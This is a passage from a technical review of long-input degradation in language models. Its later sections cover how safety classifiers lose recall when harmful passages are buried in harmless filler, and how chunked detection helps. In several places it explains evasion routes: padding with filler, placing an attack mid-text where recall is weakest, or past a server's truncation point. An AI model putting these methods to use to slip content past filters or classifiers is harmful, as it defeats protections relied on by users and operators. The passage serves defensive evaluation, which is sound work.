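Llama 3.2 1B seemed to improve, which Roig attributes to noise. The calculation suggests a simpler reason. The model fabricated far fewer answers at 128,000 tokens, which added about 6 points to its overall score, while its already poor results on the other questions got worse. Llama 3.1 8B and Granite Micro also fabricated less with the longer input. Perhaps these models more often replied that the documents did not contain the answer, which is correct only for trap questions. Similarly, a mail filter that reported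 nothing suspicious more often as messages got longer would raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

Larger models weren't always more robust. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 70% to 42% overall, ending slightly below the 8-billion-parameter version. On questions with an answer, it still led by about 41% to 32%, but its lead had been 30 points at 32,000 tokens. All three Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters or more lost over 26 points, whereas DeepSeek V3.1 lost 5.

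Training seems to matter at least as much as size. At 32,000 tokens, the original Qwen3 4B scored 55%, the original Qwen3 14B scored 68%, and the August 2025 version of the 4B model scored 79%. The updated 4B model's lead over the 14B model came mostly from questions that require combining several documents, where it scored 76% and the 14B model scored 44%. On questions about a single document, the two were only 5 points apart.

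Performance on questions that require combining documents also fell fastest as inputs grew, partly because the task itself gets harder. A longer input in this study contains more documents, so a question that asks for a total may require more additions. Counting failed logins over a day gets harder for an alert triager in the same way, which is one more reason to leave the counting to ordinary code.

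Long inputs also made some models fail to finish. Replies that ran on until they hit the output limit were rare at 32,000 tokens but became common for some models at 128,000 and 200,000. Temperature zero (effectively greedy decoding) nearly always produced the most of these replies, up to 48 times as many as temperature 1. Operators tend to choose greedy decoding because it gives repeatable verdicts, but with long inputs it can make a model run out of space before it gives one. Temperature had little effect on accuracy. Temperature zero gave the best overall score in 60% of the combinations of model, length and hardware that Roig tested, usually by a small margin.

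All the small models except Qwen already score low at 32,000 tokens. Roig tested no shorter inputs, so we can't tell how much of the low scores is due to input length and how much to the difficulty of the questions.

### A sharp fall in one Qwen model

Two or three input lengths per model are too few to tell a steady decline from a sudden drop. Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, looked for a sudden drop in Qwen2.5-7B. They gave it 1,000 reading-comprehension questions without cutting or padding the texts. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced.

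Average F1 was about 0.56 for texts up to 40% of the 128,000-token window. It fell from 0.556 to 0.302 between 40% and 50%, and stayed around 0.28 for longer texts. Wang and colleagues put the threshold at 43.2% of the window and advise operators to keep inputs for this model below 40%, or about 51,000 tokens.

The paper presents the threshold as more exact than its method can make it. Its five detection methods gave estimates from 41.8% to 45.0%, but four of them share the same filtering steps, and all five searched only the middle of the window (four between 30% and 60%, the fifth between 35% and 55%). Close agreement between similar methods on the same data doesn't show that a new set of texts would give the same threshold. The paper also discarded every answer with an F1 of exactly 0 (completely wrong) or 1 (completely right). If completely wrong answers became more common with length,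 the true decline would differ from the reported one.

Another problem is that the texts were left at their natural length, which avoids the artefacts of cutting and padding but means comparing different texts at different lengths. Half came from SQuAD, which asks about single paragraphs of Wikipedia, and half from NarrativeQA, which asks about whole books and film scripts. Wang and colleagues place the SQuAD texts at 5% to 10% of the window but also give their average length as 700 characters, which is well under 1%. The threshold lies among the NarrativeQA texts, so the change of dataset can't have caused the drop directly. But books are usually longer than scripts, and questions about long novels may be harder for reasons other than input length.

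The fall at around 55,000 tokens may also partly reflect how the Qwen2.5 models reach 128,000 tokens. They don't support that length natively, which is why Roig left them out of his longer tests, and they rely on an extension that rescales how the model represents positions. Newer models with longer native windows may not fall at the same point, or at the same fraction of the window. The study is a good reason to test a model at many lengths, but it is rather weak support for 40% as a general rule.

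### Tasks that decline at different rates

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of task at up to eight input lengths, from 8,000 to a million tokens. The retrieval test hides eight linked passages in a long text. In the question-answering test, the model must identify the passages that support an answer. The code test involves answering questions about software projects and repairing them. The other four tests measure how well a model combines scattered facts, follows links, learns a classification from examples in the prompt, and remembers a long conversation.

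The smallest of the 26 models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, came last at input lengths up to 128,000 tokens. It uses about 3 billion parameters per token but has 30 billion in total, so the study provides no direct evidence about models below 15 billion parameters. It does show how much the loss on longer inputs depends on the task.

Huang and colleagues summarise each task by the average height of the curve that plots score against length. For tested lengths $\ell_0$ to $\ell_n$ with scores $s(\ell_i)$, this is

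$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{\ell_n - \ell_0}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (\ell_{i+1} - \ell_i)\,\frac{s(\ell_i) + s(\ell_{i+1})}{2}$$

Each term in the overall score is the average score between two neighbouring lengths, weighted by the distance between them. The decay is the relative difference between the overall score for lengths up to 128,000 and the overall score for lengths up to a million. Because the tested lengths double each time, the last interval makes up about half the total weight.

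Scores fell most on retrieval and question answering, with several models losing more than 40% on each. GPT-5.2 fell from 88.2 to 47.3 on retrieval and from 74.9 to 30.5 on question answering, but still scored 98 on learning from examples. GLM-5, a large open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, lost 81% of its question-answering score and nothing on learning from examples. Code scores fell much less in nearly all the models. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because code questions depend more on nearby text.

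Part of this pattern may come from how Huang and colleagues shortened long inputs. If a text exceeded a model's advertised window, their software removed the middle. A model with a window of 200,000 tokens would see only a fifth of a million-token text and couldn't find a passage that had been removed. Retrieval and question answering would suffer most from this, while a classification task with thousands of examples can lose many of them and still work. Huang and colleagues warn that results beyond 128,000 tokens reflect both real weakness and texts that don't fit. The comparison between tasks is safest for models whose windows hold the full million tokens.

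The results up to 128,000 tokens are less open to this objection, and they show that needle tests poorly predict performance on other tasks. The rank correlation between retrieval and code understanding was 0.07, so a model's rank on one was almost no help in predicting its rank on the other. Kimi-K2.6, a large model from Moonshot AI, ranked 18th of 26 on the three artificial tasks and 6th on the four more practical ones.

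Reasoning models generally declined less. Of the 15 models that wrote out their reasoning, 11 lost less than a quarter of their overall score when the longer inputs were included, while the models that answered directly lost 20% to 60%. The two groups also differ in training and age, so the reasoning may not be the cause. If it is, a filter that answers directly to save time will be less robust to long inputs.

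### Requirements that arrive over several turns

Models can perform worse in a conversation even when it isn't long. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a maths problem into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per turn. Across six tasks and 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. The models included Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest available.

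Most of the loss was in reliability. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing requirements, offered a full solution too early and then kept building on it even when later turns contradicted it. Similarly, in the running-total task, mistakes in the history made new ones more likely.

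Laban and colleagues also put all the pieces into a single message to check whether splitting the instructions had damaged them. The models did almost as well as with the original wording, so most of the loss came from spreading the instructions over several turns. Even in this check, the scores of two of the small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 13B, fell more than those of most others, so some of a small model's difficulty in conversation may be ordinary sensitivity to rewording.

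The memory test in ATLAS instead measures whether a model can answer questions about details in a long conversation, given the transcript in a single prompt. The model did not take part in the conversation, so it has no earlier answer of its own that could influence its response.

Neither result matters much for a filter that judges single emails. Both matter more for an access decider that asks for more information. If someone requests a file, gives a reason in the second turn and mentions in the fourth that they left the project last month, a model that was already likely to approve the request may still do so. Collecting all the statements into one fresh prompt before the final decision avoids some of this risk, since models did much better in the single-message check, where everything arrived together.

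### What these tests leave out

A planted sentence, such as a delivery code in the middle of an essay, is easy to spot because it differs from the surrounding text in subject and style, and the question usually repeats some of its words. An attacker instead writes the harmful part to blend in. High needle scores are therefore closer to an upper limit on what a filter will find than to an estimate.

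In nearly all the tests, the prompt also specifies what to look for. "What is the delivery code?" is a more specific request than "Is this message malicious?", which covers false invoices, stolen passwords and many other things that the prompt can't list. Roig's traps also ask about something specific, but they come closest to the filter's situation because the right response is to report that something isn't there. Five of the six small models fabricated an answer to more than 30% of the traps at 128,000 tokens.

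An average score can hide the effect of position. If a model finds every fact in the first and last thirds of a text but only 40% of those in the middle, its average is 80%. That average is a fair guide when facts are equally likely to be anywhere, but if the model is used to filter harmful text, an attacker who knows about the weak region can put the harmful passage there, where the filter's recall is 40%. The scores quoted from Roig and from Wang and colleagues are not broken down by position.

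Averages over length can mislead in the same way. A model that scores 90 at every length from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens and 50 at 128,000 gets 79 by the ATLAS formula. An operator who sees only the 79 might accept inputs of 128,000 tokens, although half the answers at that length would be wrong.

The 2026 studies also tested only older small models, mostly Qwen3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Granite versions released in 2024 and 2025, and none included the small versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 or Ministral 3. The two versions of Qwen3 4B have the same number of parameters but differed by 24 points at 32,000 tokens, so the older results don't establish a newer model's effective length. An operator has to measure it on the intended task, with messages like those the filter will receive.

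## Why earlier text loses its influence

Testing a filter at several input lengths shows how fast its accuracy falls, but not why. A suspicious sentence at the top of a long email can lose its effect because other text competes with it for attention, because it is far from the question, or because the serving software deleted it. These causes need different remedies, and a few experiments vary one while holding enough of the others fixed to tell them apart.

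### Dilution

Because attention weights add up to 1, any text added to the input takes a share from the text already there. Suppose a passage has $R$ tokens in an input of $L$ tokens. Every ordinary token has the score $s$, and every token of the passage has a score higher by $\Delta$. The softmax gives each ordinary token a weight proportional to $e^{s}$ and each passage token one proportional to $e^{s+\Delta}$. The common factor $e^{s}$ cancels, and with $w = e^{\Delta}$ the passage's share of attention is

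$$A = \frac{Rw}{Rw + (L - R)}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $w$ gives the form in *Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026), where the denominator is $R + \alpha(L-R)$ with $\alpha = e^{-\Delta}$.

If each token in a 100-token passage has 20 times the weight of an ordinary token, the passage holds 93% of the attention (2,000 / 2,150) in a 250-token input, 34% in a 4,000-token input, and only 6% in a 32,000-token input. To keep 93% at 32,000 tokens, each of its tokens would need about 4,250 times the ordinary weight, which means raising the score advantage $\Delta$ from 3.0 to 8.4. The required advantage therefore grows with the logarithm of the input length, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also points out.

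If the passage has no advantage, its share is $R/L$. *LaPA²* (2025) starts from this case and reports that, as a model wrote a long reply, attention to a fixed piece of text at the start of the input fell roughly in inverse proportion to length. The instructions in a prompt can therefore lose attention to the model's own output as well as to a long email.

Real models are less vulnerable than the formula suggests because some attention heads, which run in parallel in each layer, specialise in finding text that matches the question. If one such head gives the 100 tokens a score advantage of 10, each gets about 22,000 times the weight of any other token, and the passage keeps 98.6% of that head's attention even in a 32,000-token input. The head can then pass the content to later layers even if most other heads give it little weight. This may be why models find a planted delivery code in a very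 long text more easily than a passage that shares no words with the question.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model they trained to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a query. As the collection grew, the right document's share of one attention layer's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the size of the output barely changed. On a set of web-search questions, the model named the right document 95.8% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% of the time with 10,000 (about a million tokens). Individual attention heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, although they too became less reliable.

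Distance can't explain this result, because Gollapudi and colleagues restarted the position numbers at every document and always gave the query the same position. When they also scaled the attention scores with the logarithm of the number of documents and let some layers attend to only a few documents, accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 20%.

Dilution still explains only part of the loss. Gollapudi and colleagues also trained a conventional search model from the same Qwen model. It compares each document with the query separately, so the documents don't compete for attention, yet its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. Much of the decline must come from having a larger number of similar documents to choose from. The gap between the two models, about 20 points with both 5,000 and 10,000 documents, is a better estimate of the loss from dilution. The small model had trained on collections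 of only 256 documents, and one with more training on long inputs might lose less.

Accuracy does not fall in proportion to attention. In one of the designs in *Topology Hub Optimal Transport*, the share of the extra attention budget that went to relevant text fell from 96.2% to 1.4%, but accuracy fell only from 87% to 76%. *LongGuard* (2026), covered in the next section, also found dilution inside safety classifiers.

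*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko and Pitorro, 2025) replaces the softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them need not reduce the weight of relevant ones. On artificial tasks, models using this function handled inputs up to 1,000 times longer than those in training. Operators can't make this change through the prompt, but they can often remove quoted replies and signatures before the text reaches the model, which raises the remaining text's share of attention.

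### Distance from the question

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether long inputs hurt a model's performance even when it can find everything it needs. They put the evidence for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end and essays in between. The tasks were school maths, exam questions, programming and adding three numbers from a list of 50. In a separate test, they asked the models to copy the evidence and question exactly.

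With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly, about as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

Since essays can distract a model, Du and colleagues next replaced them with spaces. They then masked the filler, excluding it from the attention calculation. Masking makes dilution impossible, because the model attends to exactly the same tokens as in the short version. The only difference is that the evidence is farther from the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

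| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 to 47.0 | 66.0 to 32.0 |
| School maths | 86.1 to 66.5 | 64.5 to 49.4 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 to 41.7 | 53.8 to 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 to 7.3 | 34.8 to 26.9 |

These losses are strong evidence that distance alone hurts performance. Both models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on a token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Models train much less on long distances than on short ones, and Du and colleagues link their results to earlier research that identifies this imbalance as a cause.

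In another version, Du and colleagues put the spaces before the evidence and the question directly after it. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral with 30,000 spaces. They conclude that input length itself hurts performance, regardless of distance or distraction. Their experiments don't fully support this, because the spaces in this version still took part in attention and could dilute it, and a run of 30,000 spaces is unlike ordinary training text. No version both masked the spaces and kept the evidence next to the question. With rotary encoding, such a test would probably show little loss, because masked tokens at the front shift all later positions equally and leave the distances between them unchanged.

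The copying test also shows only that a model can reproduce the evidence when asked, and the model may not use it as well when solving the problem. Du and colleagues therefore propose separating the two steps. One prompt asks the model to recite the relevant information, and a fresh prompt then contains only the recited text and the problem. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the input, this raised Mistral's score on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it reached without essays. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER.

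A mail filter could likewise quote the suspicious passages of a long email first and then judge only the quotations. But if the model overlooks an attack while quoting, the second step cannot catch it. Du and colleagues say that reciting requires accurate retrieval, and they left the small models out of the RULER test because failed retrieval made these models do worse when reciting first than when answering directly. The method therefore suits questions where the filter knows what to quote, such as payment instructions or links, better than an open search for anything malicious.

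The larger closed models were steadier. GPT-4o lost no more than 8.5 points on any of the four tasks with up to 30,000 spaces. Their makers don't publish enough for us to tell whether this is due to size or to long-input training.

### The start, middle and end of the input

Researchers can separate the effect of position from that of length by moving one passage around in an input of fixed size. Nelson Liu and colleagues did this in *Lost in the Middle* (2024) and found that models used a relevant document less well in the middle of a long input than at either end, so accuracy plotted against position forms a U-shaped curve.

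Part of the usual explanation is that the first few tokens are the only ones that all later tokens can attend to. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes how models use these tokens as attention sinks, where they put attention when nothing else is relevant. But a sink is often just a start marker, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that its high weight doesn't mean it holds important information. Sinks therefore don't fully explain why the first document has an advantage. The advantage at the end is easier to explain because common position encodings favour nearby tokens and the question usually comes last.

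In a recent test, position mattered far less for the 8-billion-parameter model than distance did in the masking experiment. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents and placed the one with the answer at five positions, using 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 3.5 for Qwen3-8B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Averaged over English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, the gaps were 8.0, 4.1 and 2.2 points. A gap of 3.5 points is about 18 of the 500 questions, and chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of five scores.

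The order of the answer options affected the smallest model far more. When the prompt included five solved examples, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on exam questions varied by 56.9 points depending on where the correct option was in the list. The range was 15.3 points without examples and 5.1 when the prompt also asked the model to think step by step. For Qwen3-8B, the range was 3.7 to 6.6 points in every setup. So with a very small model, swapping "malicious" and "benign" in the list of permitted answers could matter more than moving the suspicious sentence.

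Other studies don't agree on which end has the advantage:

- *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 consistently preferred earlier items, but the strength of the preference varied at least fivefold between test conditions.
- In *Lost at the End* (2026), which combines images and text, accuracy was 45.2% with the relevant item first, 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it last.
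- *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews research in which some models favour the start and others the end, and in which the end gains influence as inputs get longer.

The contradictions in the earlier logic tests gave similarly mixed results, so an operator has to find a model's weakest position by testing.

### Designs that save memory

Full attention needs a lot of memory because the model has to keep every token's key and value vectors in a cache. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16-bit precision, the cache takes about 131 KB per token, or 4.2 GB for 32,000 tokens and nearly 17 GB for 128,000. The latter figure is about twice the size of the model at 8 bits. For most models, the cache is larger than the weights at a million tokens, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

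Most of Gemma 4's layers use a sliding window, which saves memory by keeping cache entries for only the most recent $W$ tokens. If five out of every six layers in Llama had a window of 1,000 tokens, its cache for 32,000 tokens would shrink from 4.2 GB to about 0.8 GB.

In a sliding-window layer, the last token of a 20,000-token email can't attend directly to the first line. Information from the first line can still reach it in stages, since $n$ layers with a window of $W$ tokens can carry content about $nW$ tokens. With a window of 1,000 tokens, this takes about 20 layers, and the content mixes with other text at each stage. The few full-attention layers offer a direct route, so the influence of early text depends heavily on them. Within the window, though, there is less text to dilute attention.

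Recurrent models save even more memory because they store a state, a fixed quantity of numbers that they update after each token, instead of a list of earlier tokens. The dilution formula doesn't apply to them because they have no softmax over earlier tokens, but a state of fixed size can't preserve every detail as the text grows. Hybrid models combine recurrence with attention.

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) compared the three designs on newly published scientific papers. It measured how well each model predicted the text using a compression rate, the percentage of the original file size that an ideal encoding based on the model's predictions would need. Lower rates are better, and they normally fall as a model sees more of a document. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's rate and Qwen3-8B's, near the start of the papers and further in.

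| Model | Design | Difference at 1–2 KiB | Difference at 16–32 KiB | Improvement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Attention | 0 | 0 | 1.70 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | Hybrid | 0.03 worse | 0.08 better | 1.81 |
| RWKV7-G1J-7.2B | Recurrent | 0.07 better | 0.37 worse | 1.27 |

The recurrent model started slightly ahead and fell behind as the text went on, as one would expect if it retained less of the earlier text. The hybrid model kept up with full attention and slightly overtook it. Training also made a difference. Older RWKV7 models trained on 4,096 tokens at a time fell behind by 0.41 to 0.65 points, and newer ones trained on 16,384 fell behind by 0.33 to 0.55.

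But 32 KiB of these papers is only about 7,000 to 9,000 tokens, and predicting the next word depends mostly on nearby text, so a model could do well on this test and still fail to retain one sentence from the first page. Tan and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful with purely recurrent models, but an operator would need a test with planted attacks to find out whether Falcon-H1 retains early details as well as Qwen3 does.

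### The cost of a longer window

Developers often train a model on shorter texts first, then extend its context window by adjusting the position encodings and training on longer documents. The extra training exposes the model to long distances between words, but it can weaken performance on short inputs, which make up most of a mail filter's traffic.

*Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) compared short-window and long-window versions of the same models. The Phi-3 models had 3.8 and 14 billion parameters, each in versions for 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The OLMo 3 models had 7 and 32 billion parameters, each in versions for 8,000 and 65,000 tokens. The tests used short exam, reasoning and general-knowledge questions, with and without solved examples in the prompt. The long-window versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. The long-window version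 of the larger OLMo model did better in one further comparison, which had no significance test.

The pattern is consistent, but statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of the loss. The long-window versions had also gone through extra training, so the window wasn't the only difference. To isolate the window's effect, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters from scratch on the same 10 billion tokens of books and varied only the window. Scores on language-understanding and knowledge questions were highest with a window of about 2,000 tokens, and predictions of ordinary text were best at about 8,000. Models trained with longer windows tended to do better on tests with longer passages, so the best window for a model may depend on the length of its inputs. These models are much smaller than those most filters would use.

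They also fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions accompanied by either relevant or irrelevant documents. Training with relevant documents made the models rely more on the prompt, and the gap between their accuracy with correct documents and with misleading ones widened by 18 to 43 points. Such reliance is dangerous in a filter that has to judge false claims in an email.

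Other studies have found smaller losses. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) contrasts its results on short tasks with those of an earlier study in which performance degraded. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports slight declines on common-sense reasoning and translation, and suggests that the training texts may be responsible rather than the longer window. A long advertised window therefore doesn't prove that a model is worse on short messages, but if a short-window version exists and the messages fit, the two are worth comparing.

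### Quantization and truncation

An operator may quantize a model to 4 bits to free memory for longer inputs, but this can make the model less accurate on those inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found that 4-bit versions lost up to 16% of their accuracy on RULER and a multilingual counterpart, regardless of the quantization method. The overall loss was smaller on a test of reasoning about long texts, and retrieval suffered more in languages other than English. One possible reason for the lost accuracy is that rounding errors in the position encoding build up over long inputs. A filter that works well at 4 bits on short English emails may therefore do worse on a long German thread, and a test on short messages wouldn't reveal it.

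Truncation can look like any of the other causes. If a prompt exceeds the server's input limit, the software may return an error or delete text until the prompt fits. If it deletes text without warning, the model answers as usual but from an incomplete message. Suppose a server leaves room for 4,000 tokens of prompt, and the filter sends 300 tokens of instructions followed by a 6,000-token email, so the software has to remove 2,300 tokens. Cutting from the front removes the instructions and the first 2,000 tokens of the email. Cutting from the end removes the last 2,300 tokens of the email, and a sender who knows the limit can put the attack there.

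Some software deletes text gradually instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes StreamingLLM, which keeps only the first few tokens and a window of recent ones. This limits memory use and lets the model continue indefinitely, but the first tokens serve as attention sinks and may not include the instructions.

A model's usable window can also depend on whether the server supports its design. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* treated Gemma 2's 8,000-token limit as 4,000 because vLLM, a program for serving models, didn't support the model's sliding-window layers at the time. Limits and default settings vary between programs and can change with updates, so the operator has to check both for the installed version, along with how it handles prompts that are too long.

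Truncation is also the easiest cause to confirm. The model abruptly stops finding facts in the deleted part once the prompt passes a certain length, and that length changes when the operator changes the server's limit. If the server reports how many tokens it processed, the operator can compare that number with the full prompt's token count to see whether anything is missing.

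## Safety classifiers on long, reworded and padded inputs

Long inputs are a particular problem for safety classifiers because developers train and test them almost entirely on short ones. Across the 17 benchmarks that *LongGuard* draws on, the average prompt length ranges from 8 to 182 words. A business email with a few quoted replies can be longer than that.

### A harmful passage in harmless text

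*LongGuard* tests whether a classifier still recognises a harmful passage as the amount of harmless text around it grows. The researchers took passages that existing benchmarks label safe or unsafe and inserted each one into Wikipedia text, at the beginning, the end or one of three points in between. The inputs ranged from 256 to 32,768 words (roughly 40,000 tokens). The researchers discarded any filler text that at least one of several classifiers marked as unsafe, so the correct label for the whole input is the label of the passage.

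The researchers ran 30,400 such inputs through 13 classifiers. Two of these, both from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard family, have a middle category for controversial content, so the researchers scored them once counting that category as unsafe (strict) and once counting it as safe (loose). The table shows ten of the 15 resulting rows. Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe inputs that the classifier labels unsafe, and safe recall is the share of safe inputs that it labels safe. All figures in the table are percentages.

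| Classifier | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 to 32,768 words | Unreadable outputs, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 81.1 to 79.9 | 6.5 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 67.2 to 77.8 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88.4 | 63.3 | 44.5 | 81.5 to 89.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 | 84.8 to 95.3 | 0 |
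| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 83.0 | 70.1 | 32.4 | 89.4 to 94.6 | 0.2 |
| NemotronGuard V3 8B | 78.1 | 36.9 | 16.9 | 86.3 to 54.1 | 36.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 92.1 to 98.3 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 92.6 to 98.6 | 0.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 83.8 to 56.9 | 39.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 95.8 to 100.0 | 0 |

Over all 15 rows, mean unsafe recall fell from 73.1% to 23.0%, while mean safe recall rose slightly, from 86.7% to 88.0%. The paper's text describes the change in safe recall as a fall of 1.3 points, but its table shows a rise of that size. At the longest length, the average classifier flagged 23% of the unsafe inputs and 12% of the safe ones, so its verdict was only slightly better than guessing.

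Safety classifiers lose much of their ability to detect harmful content long before an input fills the context window. Llama Guard 3 missed about three-quarters of the harmful passages at 4,096 words, or a little over 5,000 tokens. ShieldGemma derives from Gemma 2, which has a limit of 8,000 tokens, and its score had already dropped to 6.7% at a length within that limit. Its score of zero at 32,768 words isn't surprising, since that length exceeds the limit.

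Some classifiers also fail by no longer answering in the required format. The researchers counted every unreadable output as wrong, which made it a false alarm on a safe input and a miss on an unsafe one. Unreadable outputs account for most of the apparent false alarms of WildGuard and NemotronGuard V3 on the longest inputs. An operator could hold every message that gets an unreadable output, but if these outputs are about as common for safe inputs as for unsafe ones, this would hold a similar share of each.

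The most robust classifier was GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which at 20 billion parameters is larger than the other models here. But size doesn't explain the ranking, because the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard held up far better than the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. PolyGuard also flags inputs readily, and marked a third of the short safe ones as unsafe. When a classifier has such a low threshold, its confidence that an input is harmful can fall further before its verdict changes. For example, at 4,096 words, Qwen3Guard-Gen still caught 80% of the harmful passages on its strict setting but 39% on its loose one.

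Wikipedia is unlike most of the text a filter processes, so the researchers repeated the test with other filler, using 800 passages and six classifiers. Mean unsafe recall fell between the shortest and longest inputs by 41 points with real chatbot conversations, 35 points with program code and 33 points with Chinese text. Unsafe recall was only 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on the same topic as the passage than when it was random. The researchers suggest that related text keeps the topic of risk active in the model.

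### Whether dilution is the cause

A longer input changes several things at once. To test length without diluting the harmful passage, the researchers built a second set in which copies of the passage fill the whole input. Mean unsafe recall across 13 classifiers, with the two Qwen3Guard models in their strict setting, fell from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768, a loss of 18 points. The same classifiers lost 51 points with harmless filler, so removing the filler eliminated about two-thirds of the loss.

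The comparison doesn't completely isolate dilution. When copies of the passage fill the input, one is always next to the point where the model gives its verdict, so repetition also removes the distance that lowered accuracy in the masking experiments described earlier. When the passage came at the very end of a prompt, distance could hardly matter, but mean unsafe recall was still only 55% at 16,384 words and 31% at 32,768, compared with 74% for passages that made up at least half of the prompt. Distance or position also has some effect. At 16,384 words, unsafe recall on prompts was 31 points higher with the passage at either end than in the middle, compared with 7 points at 256 words.

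The researchers then looked inside six of the classifiers to see how the added text changes the verdict. They measured how much of the last input token's attention went to the harmful passage, because the model computes the scores for its answer at that token. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, this share fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value. The passage's share of the words fell much more, since the input became 128 times longer. This difference would be expected if some attention heads respond specifically to harmful text. In the set with repeated passages, attention to the harmful text rose with length.

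The next quantity is the margin, the model's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe" at the same token:

$$m = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe})$$

The classifier flags an input when the margin $m$ is above zero. Adding harmless filler reduced the average margin on harmful inputs in all six models, and in several the typical margin fell below zero, so those models typically missed harmful inputs. Repeating passages caused no such general shift.

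Attention, margin and recall all fall as inputs get longer, so some correlation between them is inevitable. The researchers therefore computed the correlations with the effect of length removed, using the six models at eight lengths each. The correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. A model that kept more of its attention on the passage than the input length would predict also tended to keep its verdict.

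Two interventions provide stronger evidence of a cause than correlations can. When the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage and the fixed parts of the template in inputs of 8,192 words or more, unsafe recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they kept an equally long piece of filler instead of the harmful passage, the classifiers still called 24% of the inputs unsafe. Shortening the input therefore doesn't help unless the harmful part survives. The 24% also means that some of the recall on long inputs doesn't come from detecting the harmful passage.

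In the second intervention, the researchers multiplied selected heads' attention to the passage. Unsafe recall rose by 1.5 points when they doubled it and by 6.4 points when they raised it eightfold, while the same change to randomly chosen heads did not help. Attention in the selected heads clearly affects recall, but 6.4 points is less than a third of what hiding the filler recovered, so these heads account for only part of the passage's effect on the verdict.

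### Checking the text in pieces

If filler dilutes the harmful passage, the obvious remedy is to give the classifier less text at a time. Chunked detection cuts an input of $L$ words into pieces of $W$ words each, which makes

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{L}{W} \right\rceil$$

pieces, and runs the classifier on each piece separately. If it flags any piece, the whole input counts as unsafe. This needs no training and no access to the model's internals.

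Splitting inputs into 256-word chunks almost removed the effect of length on the six classifiers. *LongGuard* reports F1, which here combines unsafe recall with precision. Mean F1 fell from 82.7 at 256 words to 40.2 at 32,768 words without chunking, but only from 81.7 to 78.1 with it.

The price is more false alarms, because a harmless input now has to pass $N$ tests instead of one. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability $f$, and its mistakes on different chunks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

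$$F_N = 1 - (1 - f)^N$$

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of chunks, a 64-chunk input sets off a false alarm 47% of the time. At 5% per chunk, the figure is 96%. To keep the rate for the whole input at 1%, an operator needs a classifier that wrongly flags at most about one chunk in 6,400.

The measured rates rise in the same way, though more slowly. The table gives the mean percentage of safe inputs that the six classifiers flagged, with the number of chunks in brackets.

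| Input length | 64-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
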